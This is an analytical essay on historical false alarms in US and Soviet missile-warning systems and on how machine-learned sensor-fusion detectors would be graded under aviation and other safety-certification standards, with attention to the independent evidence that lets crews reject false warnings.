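Much of the public knowledge of the procedure comes from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate inquiry by Hart and Goldwater (1980). Satellites detect the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile minutes later. The military calls this combination dual phenomenology. Sunlight on a cloud may produce an infrared signal like that of a rocket motor, but a radar will find no missile there.

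The principle was still in force three decades later. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear forces. The instruction defines warning coverage as the ability to detect a launch with both infrared and radar. Each kind of sensor is rated green if it covers at least 75% of the threat area and red if it covers less than 25%.

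Crews also check for innocent explanations. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes the process at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America. One team calls the sensor sites to ask whether they really detected a launch. Others check whether the object is already in the catalogue of satellites and debris, whether the sun is unusually active, and whether intelligence explains the report.

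In 1980, four command posts received warnings: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate in Maryland. Satellites sent their data directly to all four, as did the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. The radars that watched for intercontinental missiles sent data only to NORAD, which passed on its results. Officers at the other three posts could therefore check a NORAD report of a submarine-launched attack against both satellite and radar data, but they could check a report of an intercontinental attack only against satellite data.

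### Three conferences and a few minutes

If the data might indicate a threat, the four posts hold a missile display conference, in which duty officers compare what they see. A threat assessment conference adds senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts measures to protect bombers and command aircraft. The last step is a missile attack conference, which includes the president. Nobody had convened one by 1985, when Marsh wrote.

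NORAD's commander states how much confidence the evidence deserves. According to Marsh, confidence is high if more than one family of sensors confirms the threat, and low otherwise. The table gives Marsh's time estimates for a real attack by intercontinental missiles, which take 25 to 30 minutes to arrive.

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite report | Sensors detect the launch; computers estimate its place and direction | 2 minutes |
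| Computer evaluation | The system labels the launch a threat or no threat | 30 seconds |
| Missile display conference | Duty officers compare their data | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Threat assessment conference | Senior officers join; forces start to protect themselves | About 1 minute |
| Confidence judgment | NORAD's commander reports high or low confidence | 30 seconds |
| Missile attack conference | The president joins | About 1 minute |

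Radar confirmation arrives between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch, regardless of which step the crews have reached. If US missiles need three minutes to launch, the president has 17 to 21 minutes to decide. A submarine-launched missile can arrive in 9 to 12 minutes, which leaves the president at most three minutes to decide.

A newer timeline gives crews even less time. According to Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, satellites detect a Russian launch after one minute, and warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence by the fourth minute. On Marsh's timings, no radar would have detected an intercontinental missile by then. The two timelines are 35 years apart, but if both are roughly right, the first confidence report depends on satellites alone.

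Real conferences have taken longer than Marsh's one minute. One on 21 June 1978 lasted seven minutes, according to the White House memo *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978). NORAD traced the alarm to a computer error in a radar system that would normally be among the last to detect an attack. An attack was unlikely from the start because the sensors that should have detected it earlier had reported nothing. The order in which reports arrive can therefore help a crew reject a false one, but a seven-minute conference would take up most of a submarine-launched missile's flight.

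### How many warnings reached each step?

Hart and Goldwater report 78 missile display conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980. Crews held thousands more for routine reasons, such as harmless launches and sensor changes. NORAD's figures, which Marsh reproduces, show 999 conferences from 1977 to 1983 about possible threats. Six warnings went on to a threat assessment conference.

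Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, lists five in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) because it includes the false alarm of 6 June 1980. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), states that the alarm did not lead to a threat assessment conference. NORAD's own total for 1980 also rules out a fifth, so four is the better-supported number.

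### Exercise data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a Soviet attack entered NORAD's live warning system. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and the system sent the warning to the other command posts. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the event to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

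The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, so they noticed contradictions in less than a minute. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that officers reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar sites. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false within six minutes of the first alarm.

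By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown told Carter that no US nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown wrote within two weeks of the false alarm and had access to the military's records, but he also wanted to reassure the president, so it is hard to be sure which account is right.

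### The failed chip

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other posts to check the lines. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes how the numbers kept changing. Six minutes after the first alarm, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200, and later it showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

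Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The defense secretary put the time at two to three minutes in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980). However, the formal conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display.

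Only the first of those reasons came from how the military had designed the system. The other two depended on the fault being erratic. If the chip had sent every post the same believable number, the crews would have had only the sensor data to check it against.

The reaction also continued after the crews rejected the warning. US Pacific Command responded to the threat assessment conference by preparing its airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

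Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while trying to find its cause. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. A software change made after the first alarm should have caught the error but did not. SAC again sent crews to start their engines. NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. The fault had also appeared on 28 May, but for only six seconds, and nobody had acted on it.

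The repairs mostly gave officers more ways to check a message. NORAD added a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts, and changed the test messages so that they no longer looked like attack reports. The posts kept special voice circuits open. SAC's duty officer previously had to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer first compared NORAD's message with the direct sensor data. GAO reports that NORAD also moved its software testing to a separate $16 million facility so that exercise data could not enter the live system again.

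### Sunlight that looked like missiles

In the most famous Soviet case, the officer in charge had much less to check. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a satellite-warning centre south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported the launch of one US intercontinental missile, then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable.

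Petrov reported a false alarm after about five minutes. By his later account, he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Staff watching the satellite's visible-light images could not confirm a launch, but the conditions made those images inconclusive. Soviet ground radars could not yet have detected missiles at that distance, so the lack of radar detections supported his decision only later. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm. There is no good public evidence that Soviet nuclear forces had gone on alert.

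Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even. His decision was correct, but a different officer could reasonably have decided otherwise. The small number of missiles was a reason to doubt the warning, but that reason would not have applied to the false display of 1979, which showed hundreds.

### When the object is real

Dual phenomenology protects crews against false launch detections. It helps less when sensors detect a real object but people or computers misjudge what it is or where it is going.

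On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Its speed and path resembled those of a US submarine-launched missile. It could have been carrying a single warhead meant to explode at high altitude and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

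The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was reportedly activated for the first time in a real alert. Operators kept tracking the rocket, and after about eight minutes they could tell that it was not heading for Russia. Accounts differ on how far Russian forces prepared to respond, and some specialists think the danger has been exaggerated. A second sensor would have confirmed that the rocket was real, but the crew needed its later path or the missing notice to know that it was harmless.

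American crews had similar cases. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon called William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told his superior that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

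Then, in March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The launches were not unusual, but *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that early tracking of one missile gave a range of possible paths that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In both cases, NORAD and the Pentagon went as far as holding a threat assessment conference.

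### How much credit does the record support?

The five best-known false warnings occurred on 9 November 1979, on 3 and 6 June 1980, in 1983 (Petrov's) and in 1995 (the Norwegian rocket). None led to a nuclear launch, but five cases prove little. If people accept a serious false warning with probability p, and the cases are independent, the chance that they accept none of the five is (1 − p)⁵, which is about 5% when p is 45%. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore 45%, so the record supports a risk reduction factor of only about 2.

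A much larger factor is possible if all 999 conferences about possible threats count as trials.

| What counts as a trial | Trials | Upper bound on acceptance | Lowest supported risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five best-known false warnings | 5 | 45% | 2.2 |
| NORAD's threat assessment conferences, 1977–83 | 6 | 39% | 2.5 |
| NORAD's conferences about possible threats, 1977–83 | 999 | 0.3% | 334 |

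The last row is a misleading measure of how crews handle a convincing false attack. Most of the 999 warnings never persuaded anyone to call senior officers, and many probably involved natural heat sources or real missile tests that soon proved harmless. They show only that crews are very good at dismissing weak warnings. The first two rows are more relevant, but neither comes near the 29 cases without failure that would support a factor of 10.

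The 45% bound assumes that the two June alarms were independent, but the same fault caused both, three days apart, so the crews on 6 June had good reason to suspect the computer. Counting the two alarms as one case raises the bound to 53%. The bound also combines cases from two countries with different equipment and procedures. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because if a false warning had caused a large nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it.

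The crews in 1979 and 1980 had strong reasons to reject the warnings, and NORAD has since improved its checks. The statistical upper bound of nearly half is therefore a poor estimate of the share of false attacks they would have accepted. But an engineer who wants to claim more than a factor of about 2 needs other evidence, such as realistic exercises.

How good the record looks also depends on which outcome is counted. In all three American cases, forces took protective action because of the false data. Hart and Goldwater defend this as prudent, since bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape and starting their engines does not commit them to an attack. They conclude that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war. GAO testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both may be right, because the final human check held, but commanders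 had already acted on the warning, and Soviet officers who saw American aircraft preparing for war might have prepared too.

None of the American alarms occurred during an acute crisis. Political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officials might have reacted more dangerously if political tensions had been severe or Soviet missile tests had coincided with an alarm. The record is little help in judging this, even though a false warning would be most believable in a crisis.

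The record also contains no real nuclear attack, so it does not show whether crews would accept a true warning. In June 1980, Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack if false data had come first. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the crews had identified the error on 3 June. Brown also assured Carter that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause, but a few successes could not support so strong a claim.

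### What a fused detector could take away

A learned detector could combine satellite, radar and other data into one assessment, a process called sensor fusion. The crew would get a single report with a confidence score instead of several displays to reconcile. This is convenient, but it could remove the comparison that exposed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980.

If a fused system had been in use on 9 November 1979 and the exercise had supplied it with simulated satellite and radar data, the two sources would have agreed, and the system could have reported high confidence in an attack. Officers could still have caught the error if they had a separate route to the raw data. With only the fused report, they could not have seen that the real radars were detecting no missiles.

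Radar data that the detector has already used are not a fully independent check on its conclusion. The officer can still use them to catch a mistake in how the detector combined its data, but only if they arrive separately and the officer knows how to read them.

Marsh's estimate of the chance of accidental war shows how much this separation matters. Marsh assumes one false alarm a year, treats the alarms as independent, and calculates how often a second would follow within 27 minutes, soon enough for both to appear real while the president could still launch. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance is about 27 in 525,600, and the expected wait is 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, the window is nine minutes and the expected wait is 58,400 years.

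Those waits are much shorter if one fault can produce both alarms. If this happened in one false alarm out of 100, a double alarm would occur about once a century. If it happened in one out of ten, the wait would be about ten years. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has published the real share, but the original figure of 19,467 years is no more certain. It depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two alarms are independent, which would be harder to defend with a fused detector.

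Designers are also under pressure to hide disagreement between sources. Hayes notes that the 2011 instruction often demands "unambiguous" information, and objects that real-world information is usually degraded. A designer could meet that demand by training a detector to give one clear answer, even though the most useful thing for officers to know in 1980 was that their sources disagreed.

### The case for better fusion

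The strongest argument for fusion is that it could keep many false warnings from reaching the crew. In Marsh's account, a satellite and a radar may place the same launch in slightly different positions, so the system displays two missiles. Debris can make four or five missiles look like 30. Better fusion should reduce such errors. It could also compare each launch with a list of announced tests, which would have helped the Russian crew in 1995.

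Fewer false warnings would also leave more time to examine each remaining warning. Brown was concerned that officers would dismiss a real alarm, and fewer false warnings might make that less likely. But laboratory evidence suggests that people check a highly reliable aid less carefully.

Whether fusion reduces the danger depends on how many false warnings the detector produces and what share of them crews accept. Suppose that crews with separate evidence accept one false warning in 20, while crews who see only a fused report accept one in two. The fused detector would have to produce a tenth as many false warnings for crews to accept the same number as before. If it produced a hundredth as many, crews would accept a tenth as many. A poor human check can therefore be acceptable behind an excellent detector, but the developer has to prove that the detector is that good.

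Better fusion would not have stopped the June 1980 alarms, however, because NORAD's computers had correctly found no attack and the chip changed the message afterwards. Only a check that bypassed the faulty equipment could reveal the error.

A warning centre can fuse its data and still keep the separate evidence. It could show the fused report beside the original satellite and radar data, or have officers record a judgment from the original data before they see the fused report. This would keep most of the benefit of separate evidence if officers continued to use the separate displays and had time to do so.

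Designers must also decide how sensitive the detector should be. Hayes reports that the 2011 instruction treats warnings of missile attacks on a region differently from those on North America. Regional missiles arrive so quickly that commanders accept "the increased likelihood of false event reports" to get warnings faster. Under the regional rules, failing to report a qualifying launch counts as mission failure, while a false report leads to a cancellation message. Operators normally take two separate actions to release a report, but a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis.

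The same infrared satellites serve both regional warning and nuclear attack assessment, but a detector trained and tuned for regional warning could be a poor choice for nuclear attack assessment, even on identical data. A detector used for both would need a different threshold for each, and the nuclear crews would need to know which threshold had produced a report.

### Plans and promises

Military leaders have said openly that they want AI to help with nuclear command, but they have been less open about its role in attack assessment. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. Hayes assumes that the US warning system now includes AI applications, but names no programme and gives no evidence of what they do. He doubts that even a modernised system can track newer threats such as cruise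 missiles and drones, which is one reason the military might want more capable detectors.

Official commitments mostly concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of that decision. A US defence law enacted the next month made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI.

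In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration went further and promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Attack assessment informs that decision, so the promise covers warning crews as well as the officers who would carry out a launch.

But it does not specify what the human must be able to check. An officer with separate satellite and radar data counts as in the loop, and so does one who approves a fused report that nobody in the room can verify.

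## Does it matter that the detector is learned from data?

A learned detector should get the same criticality level as a conventional program that does the same job, because a wrong report from either does the same harm. Meeting that level is much harder for the learned detector. Aviation's usual evidence that software is correct does little to show that a trained neural network is correct, and the European regulator initially accepts no learned components at the two highest levels. Developers therefore have a reason to argue for a lower level, and the easiest argument is that a person checks the output.

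### What a high level demands of ordinary software

DO-178C, aviation's software guidance, relies heavily on two checks, traceability and structural coverage. For traceability, developers link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that verify it. They also link the code back to the requirements, since code without a requirement may do something nobody wanted. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. At Level C, tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

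Suppose engineers write a launch detector by hand. One rule might report a launch if a spot stays bright for three images in a row, unless it lies where sunlight could reflect off clouds. A reviewer can find the line of code for the sunlight exception and ask which requirement it serves. If no test has triggered the exception, the coverage measurement will show that.

A neural network has no line of code that implements a requirement about sunlight. It processes each image by multiplying and adding, using numbers called weights that a training algorithm has adjusted. There may be millions of weights, and nobody can match a particular one to that requirement. Structural coverage fails for a different reason. The same few lines of arithmetic process every image, so testers could reach 100% coverage with one picture of an empty sky. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality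 Airborne Applications* points out that a single randomly chosen input can run all of the code.

Learning the detector from data also weakens the best argument for trusting a high level. In Rushby's calculation, careful development helps by making it more likely that the software is perfect. But nobody expects a learned detector to be perfect, and engineers aim to keep its errors below an acceptable threshold. Nearly all the evidence for a low failure rate then has to come from testing.

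### Early attempts to certify learned components

In their 2021 white paper, Delseny and colleagues described the obstacles but did not claim to have removed them. Their group included engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railways. They considered only models trained on labelled examples and fixed before they enter service, but they covered every criticality level, with and without a human in the loop.

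They distinguish three sources of error in a trained model. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right answer, the training data may be a poor sample of reality, or the training algorithm may fail to find the best version of the model. Better engineering can reduce the first and third. The second depends on data, and for a launch detector the most important data do not exist, because nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack.

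Soon afterwards, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* described a route to Level D that needed no new rules. System engineers train the network and hand it to the software team, who treat it as a set of low-level requirements, the detailed instructions from which programmers write code. The team then tests the finished software against ordinary written requirements at a higher level, such as how accurate the function must be.

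At Level C and above, developers must check and trace the low-level requirements, which they cannot do when those requirements are an unreadable network. Level D omits these objectives and structural coverage, so a learned component can meet the remaining objectives. This also depends on developers not classifying the weights as configuration data. If they did, DO-178C would require them to verify all the behaviour that results from the data, which, according to the paper, is impossible for a large network.

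The analysis is sound, but Level D doesn't require anyone to understand the network, which is as hard to understand as it would be at Level A. Omitting that requirement is acceptable for a function whose failure is a nuisance, but it doesn't support the claim that the failure would be a nuisance.

In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) aimed for Level C by measuring performance instead of explaining the network. Their example is a network that finds the runway in camera images to help an autonomous cargo aircraft land. They rated a failure to detect the runway as major and set a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches.

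The method starts with the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system will work and how often each will occur. The researchers demonstrated it with two conditions, the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. An algorithm chose combinations to simulate, concentrating on those most useful for locating the boundary between success and failure, and mapped where the detector fails. The researchers then weighted the failures by how often each combination is expected to occur, which gave an overall failure probability.

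After 33 rounds, the estimate was 5.8e-3, or 58 times the limit. The researchers had stopped early to show what a developer could do next. One option was to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performed well. Another was to improve the network. A separate team would describe the failures to the developers in general terms but withhold the actual cases, so that the developers could not train on the test cases.

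This evidence is more informative than code coverage, but it suits landings better than missile attacks. An airline knows roughly how often its aircraft approach at each angle. Nobody knows how often each form of attack would occur, and an enemy might deliberately choose the conditions where the detector does worst. A warning centre cannot narrow the domain, because it has to watch for attacks in all conditions. Durand and colleagues also trained their network on all 65 airports their cargo airline uses. Developers could train a launch detector on known missile fields, but submarines and mobile launchers can fire from elsewhere.

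### Where the rules stand in 2026

In a paper for a September conference, the European regulator EASA (2026) classifies AI systems into four levels by how they share work with people. Level 0 systems process information without any link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems can decide or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems can operate with little or no human intervention. An advisory launch detector would be Level 1.

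The AI level describes who does what, while the development assurance level depends on the harm a failure could do, so a function with a low AI level may still need a high assurance level. EASA wants the assurance effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system, so a system's assistive role can reduce that effort only if people do not depend on it. Under EASA's approach to AI tools in aviation organisations, a tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does need qualification if they rely on that output in safety work without such a check. For a launch detector, the same test would depend on whether officers can confirm each report from other evidence, and their authority to reject a report would not be enough. EASA also states that simply placing a human "in the loop" is insufficient.

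Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe two further limits in EASA's guidance. At first, EASA will not accept learned components at Level A or B, and developers cannot claim a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system. Assisting people also adds a requirement, since systems at AI Level 1 or 2 should give their users explanations they can act on.

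These limits may change. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and stopped taking comments in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not published its responses by September, and that a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

The industry's own standard has a similar cap. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. According to slides on the August 2025 draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only models that learn from labelled data and do not change in service, up to Level C. Developers first assess the hazards in the usual way, and if the result is above Level C, they cannot use the standard. A system that merely assists has fewer objectives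 to meet only if the hazard assessment gives it a lower level.

The cap limits the assurance level, not the harm a failure can cause. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that in many small aircraft, Level C may be enough even when a failure would be catastrophic. A learned component in such an aircraft could therefore qualify even if its failure would kill the people on board.

The first edition also leaves out human factors, so it offers no method for showing that a crew can catch the model's errors. EUROCAE aimed to publish it in the third quarter of 2026 and planned a separate report on human factors for the end of the year.

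The FAA has started with individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show that the function complies with existing rules. Because the function only makes recommendations and the pilot is always in the loop, it is Level D, which has lighter requirements.

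Outside aviation, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI into usage levels. Level A covers AI inside a safety function, with A1 for AI that can make decisions automatically and A2 for AI that cannot. Level B covers AI that engineers use only during development. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI separated well enough that it cannot affect the function. Only level D avoids AI-specific requirements. An advisory detector would probably be A2 or C, since its output is meant to influence the crew's conclusions. TR 5469 is guidance and does not assign a safety integrity level. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to include requirements.

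### How long would a test take?

If false warnings arrive at random at a steady rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a tester needs that chance to be 5% or less, so T must be at least about 3/r.

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Level with this limit in aviation | Test time without a false warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-3 | D | 3,000 hours (4 months) |
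| 1e-5 | C | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| 1e-7 | B | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| 1e-9 | A | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |

One false warning during the test would raise the test time required for 1e-5 from 34 years to about 54. If the developer then retrained the detector to correct the fault, it would strictly be a new detector with no test hours.

Developers of ordinary software have the same problem, and they don't test for 34 years either. They can support a shorter test with traceability and structural coverage, but these provide little evidence about a learned detector.

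Recordings can make the test faster, because a computer could replay years of old satellite data in days. But the test would need 34 years of recordings from sensors like the current ones, and developers must not have trained the detector on them. Simulation can supply any number of hours, but only of conditions that somebody thought to simulate. The Soviet system in 1983 failed because of an unusual reflection of sunlight, which is the kind of event a simulator might omit.

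Three years without a false warning would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the detector produces fewer than one a year on average. That result would be useful to a warning centre, but one false warning a year is about ten times the Level C limit.

Missed warnings are harder to measure, because there are no real attacks to test against. Missile tests and space launches are the best substitutes, since a rocket motor produces a similar infrared signal whatever it carries. If the detector found all 299 launches in a test, it would probably miss fewer than one in 100 launches of the same kind. But most of these launches involve one rocket from a known site. An attack might involve hundreds of missiles at once, unfamiliar types or deliberate interference with the satellites. Developers can simulate such attacks, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator designers' predictions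 of a real one.

### Relying on the crew to reach a lower level

Suppose a hazard assessment puts a launch detector at Level B. Under the European limits, its developers would have to use conventional software, add an independent system that contains the network's errors, or argue that the crew will catch most wrong reports, so the failure is only minor and the detector needs only Level D. The third choice requires no engineering, opens a published route to approval, and reduces the test time in the table from 3,400 years to four months.

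Aviation's rules limit this argument, since a manufacturer that takes credit for the crew's response must show that pilots can recognise a failure and respond in time. But specialists judge whether pilots can do this, and those who work for the developer may know which answer lets the project continue. Engineers have underrated failures even without a learned component to protect. Some graded the silent loss of a collision warning as minor, although it required Level B.

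The opposing view is that starting with less critical functions is the responsible way to introduce a new technology. The FAA favours narrow uses at first, such as advisory functions at Level D, and expects to expand them as evidence accumulates. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA's proposed rules encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Regulators and developers can then learn how to examine training data and test results while mistakes have less serious consequences. An outright ban would provide none of that experience, and it could keep out a learned detector that was better than its predecessor.

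This is convincing when the function is low-risk because its errors do little harm. Collins's altitude adviser seems to be such a case. A poor recommendation would probably waste some fuel, and controllers would still keep the aircraft apart. The stated reason for its Level D grade, that "the pilot is in the loop", is less reassuring because it is equally true of the collision warning system TCAS II, whose main software is Level B. Giving a launch detector Level D for the same reason would ignore the greater harm its errors could do.

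Experience with harmless functions also transfers only in part. A regulator can learn from it what good training records look like, but years of sound altitude advice would reveal nothing about how often a different network misclassifies sunlight as a missile.

One safeguard is to assign the level before anyone chooses the technology. If the assessors would have put a conventional launch detector at Level B, they should require new evidence about the crew before putting a learned one at Level D. The draft industry standard partly provides this safeguard by requiring the hazard assessment first, but it cannot stop an assessor from keeping the cap in mind.

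### Can the detector help the crew to check it?

Developers can try to strengthen the human check instead of assuming it. Ryan reports that Kairós Aeroespacial, whose cockpit decision aid was a finalist in an EASA competition in September 2026, says its software makes its reasoning traceable to the crew and that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". The claim about the decision-maker concerns authority and would not help a pilot discover that the software is wrong. Traceable reasoning could, but only if the pilot can compare it with something else.

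A confidence score is the simplest aid, but it comes from the same network as the report, so both may be wrong for the same reason. The Soviet system rated its false warning in 1983 as highly reliable. Even a score that was accurate in training can mislead when real launches are much rarer in service. Suppose half of the training examples were missiles. A score of 0.9 then means that the signal is nine times as likely to come from a missile as from something else. If only one signal in 1,000 comes from a missile in service, a signal with that score has about a 0.9% chance of being a missile. A score of 0.999 would raise the chance to only 50%. Developers can correct the scores if they know the true proportion of missiles, but for nuclear attacks they have to guess it, and it may change during a crisis.

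EASA wants explanations for users as well as developers, and its guidance asks for information that is understandable, relevant and timely. Durand and colleagues think certification should depend on how well the whole system performs and does not require looking inside the network. Their position makes sense for an aircraft with no pilot to read the explanation. But if the safety case relies on a crew to catch errors, the crew needs information it can check. A statement such as "three satellites saw the signal for 40 seconds" gives an officer facts to verify, provided that the officer can see the satellite data separately.

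An out-of-distribution monitor warns that an input is unlike the model's training data, so the model's answer may be unreliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates possible gaps in what a model has learned with a car that reads road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the intended domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that the data did include. A monitor that compares new inputs with the training data has a fair chance of flagging the first two signs. It would probably miss the third, because that sign resembles the training data.

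For a launch detector, such a monitor could catch some false warnings. It might flag a damaged sensor, or sunlight at an angle absent from the training data, which would give officers a specific reason to doubt the report. It would help much less if the events of November 1979 were repeated, when a simulated attack entered the live warning system. Developers have no real attacks to train on, so they would have to use simulated ones, and the monitor might then fail to flag an exercise. A real attack might differ more from the training data than the exercise did, so officers who had learned to dismiss flagged reports could dismiss a real warning.

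Conventional checks on the output reduce some of this dependence on training data. In the landing system, ordinary software tests whether the detected corners could belong to a runway and whether the aircraft's estimated position has suddenly jumped. Similar software could check whether a missile reported by a launch detector accelerates like a real rocket. Engineers can trace and test such software in the usual way, and it could reject many of the network's errors before they reached the crew. A realistic exercise would still pass these checks because its missiles would follow plausible paths. To reject the exercise, officers would need satellite and radar data that had not come through the same system.

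## What level should a learned missile-warning detector get?

On aviation's scale, a learned missile-warning detector belongs at Level A if its crew gets no credit for catching errors, and at Level B if the crew gets as much credit as a separate radar could support. This is an illustration by analogy, because none of the standards described so far sets a level for attack assessment.

### Grading five failures

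Suppose the detector reads infrared satellite images and reports the place, time, heading and number of missiles. The crew also has a radar, which sends its data by a separate route and provides no input to the detector. The threat is an attack by land-based intercontinental missiles, which take 25 to 30 minutes to arrive. Late warning is a fifth failure condition, in addition to the four described earlier.

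| Failure condition | Worst credible effect | What the crew could use to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False attack warning | Leaders order a nuclear strike on a country that has not attacked | A radar that shows nothing; original satellite images; calls to sensor sites |
| Missed attack | Missiles arrive before leaders know of them | A radar alarm several minutes later |
| Wrong size or origin | Leaders strike the wrong country, or respond to one missile as if it were hundreds | Radar tracks; original satellite images |
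| Late warning | Leaders decide in a hurry | Nothing can restore the lost minutes |
| Silent loss | Same as a missed attack, for as long as the fault lasts | A self-test alarm; a known space launch that the detector did not report |

The next table gives the level without human mitigation credit, followed by the lowest level that credit could reasonably support.

| Failure condition | Aviation | SIL | Nuclear power | US military index | What the lower level depends on |
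|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False attack warning | A → C | 4 → 3 | Type A → lower grade | 1 → 2 | Wholly on the crew's judgment |
| Missed attack | A → B | 4 → 3 | Type A → lower grade | 1 → 2 | A radar alarm, then the crew |
| Wrong size or origin | A → C | 4 → 3 | Type A → lower grade | 1 → 2 | Wholly on the crew's judgment |
| Late warning | B → B | 3 → 3 | Type A → lower grade | 1 → 2 | A radar that leaves enough time |
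| Silent loss | A → C | 4 → 3 | Type A → lower grade | 1 → 2 | A self-test alarm, then the crew |

A false warning is catastrophic if leaders act on it. If the crew always rejects it, its only effect is disruption. For that disruption, a rating of major (Level C) is easier to defend than minor (Level D), because in 1979 and 1980 forces began preparing for war before the crews had finished rejecting the warnings.

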